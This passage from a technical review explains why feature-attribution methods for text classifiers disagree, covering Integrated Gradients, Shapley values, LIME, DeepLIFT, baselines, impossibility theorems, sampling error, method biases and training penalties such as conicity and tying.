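| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
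| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unweighted linear fit to all eight combinations of words | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For the whole review, $a + b$ is 2, which is above the cap of 1. A small change to either praise word has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Leave-one-out also gives zero for each praise word, because the other one keeps the sum at the cap. With Integrated Gradients, all three inputs rise from 0 to 1 together and $a + b$ reaches the cap halfway, so each praise word has a gradient of 1 on only the first half of the line. For the Shapley values, whichever praise word comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. The linear fit is a simplified LIME. Its coefficient for "superb" is the average output with the word (1.1) minus the average output without it (0.6).

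"Nice" ranks first under the gradient and leave-one-out, and last under the other three methods. Tau-b, which corrects for ties, is −1 between the two groups. (Without the correction, tau is −0.67.)

All five lists are correct, but they suit different purposes. An editor who wants to know whether deleting "superb" would change the label needs leave-one-out. Leave-one-out would mislead someone who wants to know why the review scored so much higher than an empty one, because "nice" would appear to be the only reason.

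The split also separates methods within the same family. Leave-one-out is a perturbation method but matches the gradient here, while Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, matches the Shapley values.

The last three methods also stop agreeing when the review has more redundant words. With four interchangeable praise words, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each of them 0.25. The linear fit gives each only 0.125, because a praise word changes the output only when the other three are absent, which happens in one eighth of the combinations. "Nice" still scores 0.2, so it now ranks last under Shapley values and first under the linear fit.

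### Slopes, contributions and attention weights

Gradient and gradient times input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a linear model. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 1$, the gradient is (3, 1) and gradient times input is (0.3, 1). The gradient gives the change in output per unit of each input, while gradient times input gives each input's contribution to the output of 1.3. With text, a word with a short embedding vector can have a large gradient and still contribute little.

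Attention weights can also rank words differently from their contributions. Suppose a model gives three words the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their hidden states are the single numbers 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. The words contribute 0.06, 0.15 and 0.20 to the weighted average, so the word with the largest attention weight contributes least. If the weights stay fixed, each one is the derivative of the weighted average with respect to that word's hidden state, so this is another case of slopes differing from contributions.

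Removal can support either ranking. If someone sets the hidden state of the word with weight 0.6 to zero, the output falls by that word's contribution, from 0.41 to 0.35. If they delete the word instead, the model rescales the other two weights to add up to 1, and the output rises to 0.875. The leave-one-out scores for deletion are −0.465 for that word and 0.039 and 0.177 for the other two. The word with the most attention ranks first by absolute score, but last if the signs are kept, as it does by contribution.

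### Five choices behind an attribution

In a July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey trace many differences of this kind to five choices. Not every method involves all five.

| Choice | What it determines | Example for text |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The output when some words are absent | Insert padding, or average over words that fit the context |
| Reference | The input used for comparison | Zero vectors or mask tokens |
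| Path | The route from the reference to the input | All words together, or one after another |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts count, and how much | One word missing, or a random selection missing |
| Conservation rule | How each layer divides the score among its inputs | DeepLIFT's Rescale or RevealCancel |

The choice of value function matters most when words occur together. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" appear in half of all texts, always as a pair, and a model outputs 1 if "Francisco" is present and 0 otherwise. If absent words are filled in independently of the rest of the text, "Francisco" has a Shapley value of 0.5 and "San" has a value of 0. If the value function is instead the expected output given the remaining words, the presence of either word implies the presence of the other. Whichever word is added first then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so both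 have a Shapley value of 0.25, and "San" gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

Sarpong and Commey describe a long dispute over whether the replacement for a removed word should depend on the words that remain. Supporters of independent replacement object that conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Their opponents reply that independent replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur, such as "Francisco" without "San".

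Sarpong and Commey use $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) to show the effect of the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from the baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) from (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs between that baseline and the input.

Changing the path can have the same effect with the baseline left at (0, 0). If $x_1$ rises to 1 before $x_2$ starts to move, the output stays at zero until $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The total is 1 on every path between these two points, but the path determines how it is split between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

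A different path can turn a gradient method into a perturbation method. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) introduces a version of Integrated Gradients that moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding, while the other words stay in place. Since only that word changes, its gradients along the path add up to the output for the full text minus the output with the word masked. Before normalisation, this is the same score as leave-one-out with a mask token. In the review example, this method gives (0, 0, 0.2) and ordinary Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.2).

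Leave-one-out and Shapley values use different altered texts. Leave-one-out measures a word's effect only when all the other words are present, while the Shapley value averages the word's effect over every order in which the words could be added.

Conservation rules help explain why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can diverge. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work showing that the two methods coincide for small changes in the input if the network contains only linear layers and monotonic non-linear functions that act on one number at a time, with no attention or skip connections. DistilBERT has both attention and skip connections, and the two methods barely agree on it. Breaking these conditions makes disagreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. An LSTM also breaks them, because its gates multiply signals together, but the two methods agreed closely for Neely and colleagues' LSTM on film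 reviews.

Someone who knows how attribution methods differ can learn something about the model from their disagreement, so Sarpong and Commey go too far in concluding that "disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model." If the effects of the words simply added up, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would give identical scores for the same baseline. When their exact scores differ, the words must interact in the model. In the review example, the gap between 0 and 0.5 arises only because "superb" and "wonderful" overlap.

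### Changing the baseline

Suppose a classifier adds up a number for each token, and three words have the numbers 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Integrated Gradients gives the words these same scores when the baseline is a zero vector. If the baseline is instead a padding token with the number 0.45, the scores become 0.05, −0.15 and −0.35. The order from highest to lowest stays the same, but the order by absolute size is reversed. Ranking the words by absolute score would therefore give a tau of −1 between two runs of the same method on the same model.

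*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* measures how far common baselines are from neutral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a language model's output on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens:

| Text | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
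| All padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

Integrated Gradients scores add up to the model's output on the text minus its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. If a text of 100 tokens has an output of 2, its scores therefore add up to 1.93 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.88 with a baseline of padding. For very short texts, the model's output isn't close to zero on either baseline.

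Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's output is near zero, so that the scores reflect the input rather than the baseline. By this standard, mask tokens are the better baseline for all but the shortest texts. However, an output near zero can result from large positive and negative effects that cancel out, which would still distort the scores of individual words.

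Researchers disagree about which baseline to use for text. The original recommendation was a zero vector. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in the scores from Integrated Gradients and guessed that the zero baseline was the cause. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues against the padding token because its embedding is untrained and may be close to some words and far from others by chance. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* raises the opposite concern, that training may change the padding embedding. Both prefer the mask token, which a model like BERT learns to treat as a gap that any word might fill. But such a model normally sees masks among real words, so a text made up only of masks is unusual input.

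Mask tokens can't serve as the baseline for most generative models, which are trained to predict the next token without any masks in their input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses mask tokens as the baseline for its own model, which was trained with them. The paper points out that models without such training have never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

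Attributions can also depend on whether the baseline replaces special tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines for a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). Every baseline kept the classification and separator tokens unchanged, which fixes their attribution scores at zero. If a baseline replaced these tokens as well, they could receive some of the attribution that would otherwise go to the words.

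Results reported for "Integrated Gradients" may come from any of several methods. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats it as eight methods, one for each combination of two baselines, two step counts (100 or 1,000) and two outputs (the probability or the raw score).

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. They trained small neural networks on simulated tables of data. In one simulation, a variable with an average of 2 adds its own value to the outcome. Its typical score is 2 when the baseline is zero, but zero when the baseline is the average, although the variable matters just as much to the model. Once the variables were centred on zero, most methods other than plain gradients largely agreed.

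In Koenen and Wright's simulations, little other than the choice of baseline could make the methods disagree. The outcome was always a sum of separate effects, and for such a sum Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give the same scores if they share a baseline. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they did not test interactions or correlated variables, both of which are very common in text. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, so a difference in baselines can't explain why the two methods hardly agreed on DistilBERT.

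### Attributions as approximations of the model

An attribution can also serve as a simple model of the classifier, with the scores as its coefficients. To predict how far the output will drop when some words disappear, add up the scores of those words. In the review example, the two lists of scores make different mistakes:

| Words removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by leave-one-out | Drop predicted by Shapley values |
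|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| superb, wonderful | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| nice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| all three | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of removing any single word, while Shapley values correctly predict the effect of removing both praise words. No list of scores can do both, because "superb" and "wonderful" would each need a score of 0 and their scores would have to add up to 1.

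Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight common methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the real model $f$ in this way:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $x_0$ is the input, $\xi$ is a random change to it, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the changed input. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of the changes defines the neighbourhood in which $g$ should be accurate. The eight methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

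| Change to the input | Loss | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | Squared difference in outputs | C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs |
| Add random noise | Squared difference in gradients | SmoothGrad, and the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| Shrink the whole input towards zero by a random factor | Squared difference in gradients | Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input as the factor approaches 1 |
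| Set some features to zero | Squared difference in outputs | LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out |

Han and colleagues conclude that methods disagree because they approximate the model in different neighbourhoods with different losses. They support this with a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, its worst loss is at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. By the definition of $d$, every linear model has a loss of at least $d$ on some input, so its worst loss is at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

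In the review example, the best linear model (with a constant term) is off by 0.25 on every combination of words, and any other linear model is off by at least that much on one or more of them. The theorem is true but rather weak, because the neighbourhood in which an explanation fails may contain only texts that nobody cares about. One method could still be better than another on every text of interest, and the theorem doesn't imply that two methods must disagree.

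The theorem also can't explain the reversal in $f = 3x_1 + x_2$. A linear model can match this function exactly, so $d$ is zero. Han and colleagues show that SmoothGrad and the plain gradient recover the weights, while Integrated Gradients, LIME and the other methods that scale the input or set features to zero recover weight times input. They trace the extra factor of the input to how these methods define the loss, and a small change to the definition would remove it.

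Han and colleagues also found this division in their experiments. On a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 continuous features, the plain gradient resembled SmoothGrad, and the other two gradient methods resembled LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out. The researchers then tested how well each method identified unimportant features. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise to those features, and the other five did best when it set them to zero, so the ranking depended partly on the choice of test.

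DeepLIFT does not fit the framework, and attention weights are not among the eight methods, so the framework does not explain several of the lowest correlations on DistilBERT. Han and colleagues also say that none of the eight suits discrete inputs in general, where a feature can take many separate values, as a word can. LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out are suitable when the input records only whether each word is present or absent.

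### What the impossibility theorem proves

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is not about whether attribution methods must disagree, although researchers often cite it as proof that they must. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement is "mathematically unavoidable".

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the model behaves near the input. For example, does the output rise or fall if the feature increases slightly? The theorem has three main conditions:

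- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The feature is continuous, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
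- The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any given way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, every rule for deciding between two possible behaviours from the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Specificity is the guaranteed probability of a correct decision when the model behaves in one way, and sensitivity is that probability when it behaves in the other way. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than random guessing.

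The proof constructs two models that have the same score but opposite behaviour. Suppose there is one feature, with a value of $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises with a slope of 1.5 until $x = 0.8$ and then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Near the input, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling, but a user can't determine the direction from the score.

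The general proof uses models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature. All complete and linear methods give identical scores on such models, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree perfectly there and still fail to answer the user's question. The theorem therefore shows that these methods can fail even when they agree, but it doesn't show that they ever disagree.

The result also does not cover every attribution method. The plain gradient is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood around the input is small enough.

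The theorem concerns the worst case, but the problem also arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test of local behaviour. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat random guessing on the images.

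None of the datasets contained text, and the result doesn't carry over easily to it. A slightly changed embedding is usually not a word, so few users would ask about it. They are more likely to ask what happens without a word, and then the baseline is the input without that word. If the effects of the words add up, a complete and linear method answers this question exactly. If the words interact, it may not, as in the example of "superb" and "wonderful". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model on the relevant changes, which for the removal of a single word is leave-one-out.

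*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that what we can learn from a local explanation depends on the set of possible models. If the model could be any polynomial, we can't infer anything about its labels at other inputs from its output and gradient at one input, because for any combination of labels, there is a polynomial that fits. If the gradient is bounded and can only change gradually, the same information narrows down the possibilities.

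*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is also easy to confuse with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues because of its similar name. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently. For example, if one model relies on "San" and an equally accurate one on "Francisco", a single ranking can't be faithful to both. This result concerns differences between models, whereas the disagreement between attribution methods arises within a single model.

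### When two methods have the same aim

Saying that two methods measure different things is a convincing explanation only if the difference predicts the disagreement, as it does in the examples with three words. Any two methods differ in some respect, so without this condition someone could defend both methods whatever the disagreement.

This explanation does not easily account for the disagreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Both are supposed to estimate Shapley values, yet their rankings on DistilBERT are nearly unrelated. If both are estimating the same values, at least one must be estimating them poorly.

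Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP can both differ from the Shapley values even in a tiny network. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Neither input raises the output without the other, so the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5). On the straight line from the baseline, $x_2$ is always the smaller input, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1), and so does Grad-SHAP if this is its only baseline. Deep-SHAP also gives (0, 1) if it uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and the network computes the minimum as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. This contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of Deep-SHAP as exact for networks of linear layers and units of the form $\max(0, z)$ with a single baseline.

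In this network the two methods are wrong in the same way. In a transformer they can be wrong in different ways, because attention multiplies weights by values and both depend on the input. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5). A DeepLIFT program that used the ordinary derivative for products would give (1, 1), which adds up to twice the actual change in output. Multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because the gates of an LSTM also multiply signals, and Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP agreed well for Neely and colleagues' LSTM on film reviews.

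Random sampling probably adds to the disagreement but is unlikely to be the main cause. The two SHAP methods build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which use no random baselines and agree just as poorly on DistilBERT.

In Koenen and Wright's simulations on tabular data, an easier setting, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP gave similar scores, and both correlated strongly with the true effects. The two methods' disagreement on DistilBERT is therefore better described as a failure of approximation than as a difference in what they are meant to measure.

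Estimating the Shapley values directly from many random token orders, with the same baseline, would show which method is further from them. For a 20-token sentence, 1,000 orders take about 20,000 runs of the model. That is too slow for routine use, but feasible for a sample of sentences and a model as small as DistilBERT.

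## Biases of the methods and properties of the model

Two methods meant to measure the same thing can disagree if one is noisy or favours certain words or positions regardless of what the model does. Some models are also harder than others to describe with one score per token. Researchers have raised agreement between methods by changing how they train the model.

### Sampling error

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate their scores from random masked copies of a text, so two runs on the same prediction give different scores. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this difference for KernelSHAP in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. They explained two BERT classifiers, one for Yelp restaurant reviews and one for MNLI sentence pairs, on 500 texts each, and repeated every explanation with five random seeds. The table compares pairs of runs.

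| Masked copies per text | Yelp, Spearman | Yelp, shared tokens in top 5 | MNLI, Spearman | MNLI, shared tokens in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | .04 | 0.4 | .06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | .16 | 1.1 | .24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | .37 | 2.5 | .52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | .63 | 3.7 | .76 | 4.1 |

With 200 copies, a common choice, two runs on the same Yelp review have about one of their top five tokens in common. The problem is already noticeable at 20 tokens and gets worse with longer texts.

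Noise of this size limits how well KernelSHAP can agree with anything else. If repeated runs of two methods have correlations of $r_A$ and $r_B$ with themselves, and their errors are independent, then

$$\text{observed correlation} \approx \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

This is exact only for Pearson's correlation but is a reasonable guide for ranks. A method that returned the exact Shapley values would have a correlation of only about 0.40 with a single KernelSHAP run on Yelp that used 200 copies, and 0.79 with one that used 8,000.

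Sampling error can be detected by running the method several times and averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does for LIME on document images. The size of the differences between scores can't replace this check, because with 25 copies on Yelp the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero even though the rankings were almost unrelated. It's hard to know in advance how many copies are enough. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from tabular data and found only three features that LIME selected every time. For KernelSHAP, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) introduced confidence intervals and a way to detect when the scores have settled.

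### Which words the methods select

A method might also favour certain kinds of words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* by looking at the part of speech of the four highest-scored tokens in each sentence pair. They used the same DistilBERT set-up and six methods as in their earlier work on e-SNLI.

The methods fell into two groups. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (with or without the final multiplication by the input) selected punctuation marks for about 10% of their top four tokens. Partition SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient selected less punctuation, and their choices resembled those of the human annotators. Differences were statistically significant in 25 of 36 comparisons between the groups and in none within them.

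Kamp and colleagues think punctuation scores highly because of the methods, not the model. Nearly every input consists of two sentences that each end in a full stop, so a full stop can't indicate the label. This doesn't quite rule out the model as the cause, since it might still need the first full stop to separate the two sentences.

The 10% share of punctuation among the selected tokens may reflect the makeup of the input rather than a preference. Two full stops among 21 to 24 tokens make up 8 to 10% of the input, so a random choice of four tokens would include about as much punctuation. Near-random selection would also explain why the three methods select similar kinds of words but agree poorly on which ones, since each would reproduce the text's mix of word classes without selecting the same words.

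The same doubt applies to a second finding, about noun phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 of these phrases that four of the methods had all selected in some form. The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. Gradient times input selected the determiner in about half of those cases. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a systematic preference, but a method that picked one of the two words at random would also select the determiner about half the time.

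### Comparing phrases instead of tokens

If one method highlights "the" and another highlights "ships", they have selected different tokens from the same phrase. To measure agreement on phrases, Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide each input into short phrases, about 15 for every 24 tokens, and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. They derived the number of selected tokens from each attribution (the "dynamic k" of their earlier paper) and used the same scale, on which two methods with no overlap score 0.5.

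Average agreement rose from 0.61 on tokens to 0.69 on phrases. Two random selections would score 0.54 on tokens and 0.57 on phrases, so the margin over chance seems to grow from 0.07 to 0.12. But these chance levels are for four selected tokens, and dynamic k selects up to seven, which makes overlap more likely.

For a fairer comparison, Kamp and colleagues also shuffled each method's scores among the tokens of the same sentence and measured how well the shuffled attribution agreed with the original. The table shows these baselines next to each method's lowest and highest agreement with the other methods.

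| Method | Tokens, shuffled | Tokens, other methods | Phrases, shuffled | Phrases, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .56 | .56–.78 | .64 | .64–.82 |
| LIME | .57 | .57–.78 | .65 | .65–.82 |
| Plain gradient | .56 | .58–.68 | .64 | .66–.73 |
| Gradient times input | .59 | .56–.60 | .68 | .64–.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | .60 | .58–.59 | .69 | .66–.68 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | .58 | .58–.64 | .66 | .66–.70 |

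The shuffled baselines average 0.58 on tokens and 0.66 on phrases. Real agreement is about 0.03 above chance in both cases, so comparing phrases doesn't improve on comparing tokens. For Partition SHAP and LIME, the pair that agrees best, the margin is slightly smaller on phrases. Methods sometimes choose different words in the same phrase, but this explains little of the disagreement in this data.

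Integrated Gradients without the multiplication by the input agrees with every other method slightly less than with a shuffled copy of itself. This is partly because of the selection rule, which picks tokens that score above the sentence average. Negative scores lower that average, so the rule selects too many tokens. When Kamp and colleagues used the average of the positive scores instead, every method's agreement was above its shuffled baseline.

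### Models with nothing to learn

In natural text, it's hard to tell whether a method favours a word or the model does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tried to separate the two with a task no model can learn. They generated texts of 20 random tokens and gave them random labels. One dataset mixes "table", "the" and full stops, another contains only full stops and commas, and each text in the third is a random ordering of different punctuation marks.

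They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, with ten random seeds each. As expected, accuracy stayed at chance level. They then applied the same six methods to 1,000 test texts and recorded which token scored highest in each and its position. If there were no bias, the top token should fall on each of the 20 positions equally often.

For each method $a$ and seed $s$, this gives a distribution $P_a^{(s)}$ over positions (or over kinds of token). Pooling the ten seeds gives $P_a$. Kamp and colleagues compare distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, $\mathrm{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They define three measures:

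$$\text{Bias-cons}_a = \operatorname*{mean}_{s < s'}\, \mathrm{JS}\big(P_a^{(s)}, P_a^{(s')}\big), \quad \text{Bias-agg}_a = \mathrm{JS}(P_a, U), \quad \text{Bias-attr}_a = \operatorname*{mean}_{b \neq a}\, \mathrm{JS}(P_a, P_b).$$

Bias-cons measures how much a method's preferences change from seed to seed, so a high value means low consistency. Bias-agg is the distance from the uniform distribution $U$, and it combines the effects of the model and the method. Bias-attr is the average distance from the other five methods. Kamp and colleagues interpret Bias-attr as isolating the method's effect, since all the methods explain the same models.

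The next table gives Bias-agg and Bias-attr for position on the dataset of full stops and commas, where the biases were strongest.

| Method | BERT, Bias-agg | BERT, Bias-attr | ModernBERT, Bias-agg | ModernBERT, Bias-attr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | .26 | .21 | .26 | .26 |
| LIME | .23 | .20 | .07 | .31 |
| Plain gradient | .53 | .38 | .66 | .51 |
| Gradient times input | .37 | .23 | .36 | .26 |
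| Integrated Gradients | .11 | .28 | .16 | .26 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | .31 | .26 | .34 | .27 |

The plain gradient has by far the strongest position bias. On ModernBERT, it gave the top score to the first token much more often than to any other. It also had the highest Bias-attr for position in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. A randomisation test ruled out chance as the reason for the differences between seeds.

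In all six combinations, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from uniform. The same was true for kinds of token in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an unusual explanation is more likely to be unreliable, which is relevant to whether to trust the majority of methods.

The pattern is less informative than it looks, because if most methods are fairly close to uniform, a method that is far from uniform will also be far from the others. The relationship does not hold below the top of the ranking. On ModernBERT, LIME has the second highest Bias-attr in the table but the lowest Bias-agg, and the same is true of Integrated Gradients on BERT. In both cases, the method differs from the rest because it is less biased.

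The model also affects the result. Averaged over methods, position bias on the third dataset was 0.30 for BERT and 0.06 for ModernBERT. Bias towards certain kinds of token was usually higher for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off between the two types of bias, but two models are too few to establish one.

A task that can't be learned has a serious drawback as a test, because models trained on it barely respond to their input. When Kamp and colleagues deleted the top token, or everything except the top token, the predicted probabilities hardly changed, whichever method ranked the tokens. All tokens are about equally unimportant, so the top token's score may be only slightly higher than the others. The experiment shows where a method's highest score falls when there is no signal, but not whether this bias would outweigh a real signal.

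The plain gradient is an exact derivative, so if it is usually largest at the first position, the output is usually most sensitive to small changes there. The model could have acquired that sensitivity in pretraining. Kamp and colleagues attribute the first-position bias to the method because the other methods don't share it. But methods that measure contributions needn't show the same pattern as the gradient, so this difference doesn't show that the gradient is wrong.

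The second experiment used a task that the models could learn, detecting whether a text describes a cause and its effect. Each input joins three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the data includes every set of three in all six orders. If one sentence contains the strongest signal, it appears twice in each position, so the highest-scoring token from a method that follows the signal should fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often.

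Both models reached an F1 score above 0.98, and the biases were much smaller. BERT's attributions leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially for non-causal texts, which contain no signal. For causal texts, the most biased method was Integrated Gradients on BERT and Partition SHAP on ModernBERT (0.11, against 0.01 for LIME). The plain gradient was no longer the outlier, so its strong preference for certain positions in random texts is a poor guide to its behaviour on a model that has learned its task.

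### Entangled hidden states

Other researchers looked for the cause of disagreement in the model's hidden states. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that a classifier is trained only to predict the label, so its hidden state at each position need not keep information about the word there. The hidden states may then become so similar that each represents the whole text more than its own word. Jukić and colleagues call this entanglement.

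Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measure this similarity with a quantity called conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t.$$

If all $T$ hidden states point in the same direction, conicity is 1. If they have equal length and are at right angles to each other, conicity is $1/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.23 for a sentence of 19 words and 0.02 for a hospital record of 2,188 words. In ordinary LSTM classifiers, Mohankumar and colleagues found 0.68 and 0.46 on datasets with these average lengths.

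High conicity makes attention weights less meaningful. If two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weighted average of (1, 0.08), and the reverse weights give (1, −0.08), so the output layer receives nearly the same vector either way. With the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same two sets of weights give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). An output layer could in principle amplify the small difference in the first case, but when Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of ordinary LSTMs, the output barely changed on several datasets.

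There are two common ways to counter this during training. One adds conicity to the loss as a penalty, which pushes the hidden states apart. The other, which Tutek and Šnajder introduced as tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state and the embedding $e_t$ of its own word:

$$\text{tying}(H, E) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2.$$

Tying also keeps the hidden states apart, since different words have different embeddings.

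With the conicity penalty, Mohankumar and colleagues raised the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients on 13 of 14 tasks. It rose from 0.71 to 0.83 on SST and from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. They report an average relative increase of 65%, but two tasks with starting correlations below 0.2 inflate that figure. The mean correlation across the 14 tasks rose from 0.54 to 0.76.

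The penalty also shifted attention weight away from punctuation. On Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, its share of the attention fell from 29% to 3%. On Amazon reviews, its share fell from 34% to 14%.

Two tests besides the correlations also show that the penalty made attention weights a better guide to what the model uses. When Mohankumar and colleagues deleted hidden states in order of attention, the label generally changed much sooner in the models trained with the penalty. They also trained a separate system to find a short selection of words that was enough for each model's prediction. On IMDb reviews, the share of attention on those words rose from 47% to 76% with the penalty.

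However, the penalty may work partly by making the LSTM rely less on context. On SST, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%, about the same as a model that processes each word separately (80.1%). The two models were also nearly equal on IMDb. Jain and Wallace had found high correlations in a model without context. But this can't be the only explanation, because the penalised LSTM remained five points more accurate than the model without context on Amazon reviews. On the first bAbI task, it answered every question correctly, while the model without context answered 42% correctly. On CNN, though, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the penalty.

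### Agreement among gradient methods after training with a penalty

Jukić and colleagues suspected that entanglement also causes gradient methods to disagree with each other, since these methods have to trace a prediction back through the same mixed hidden states. They trained their LSTM and DistilBERT with each penalty and again compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over all six pairs. (Kendall's tau was lower throughout but also rose with tying on every dataset.)

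| Dataset | LSTM, no penalty | LSTM, conicity | LSTM, tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | DistilBERT, conicity | DistilBERT, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | .66 | .70 | .88 | .31 | .48 | .57 |
| SST | .65 | .90 | .86 | .28 | .27 | .60 |
| TREC | .52 | .98 | .93 | .35 | .34 | .53 |
| IMDb | .72 | .64 | .80 | .36 | .42 | .51 |

Tying raised agreement on all four datasets with both models. On SST with DistilBERT, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.60, while the F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. No dataset lost more than three points of F1 with either model, partly because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept the F1 score on validation data within three points of the original model's.

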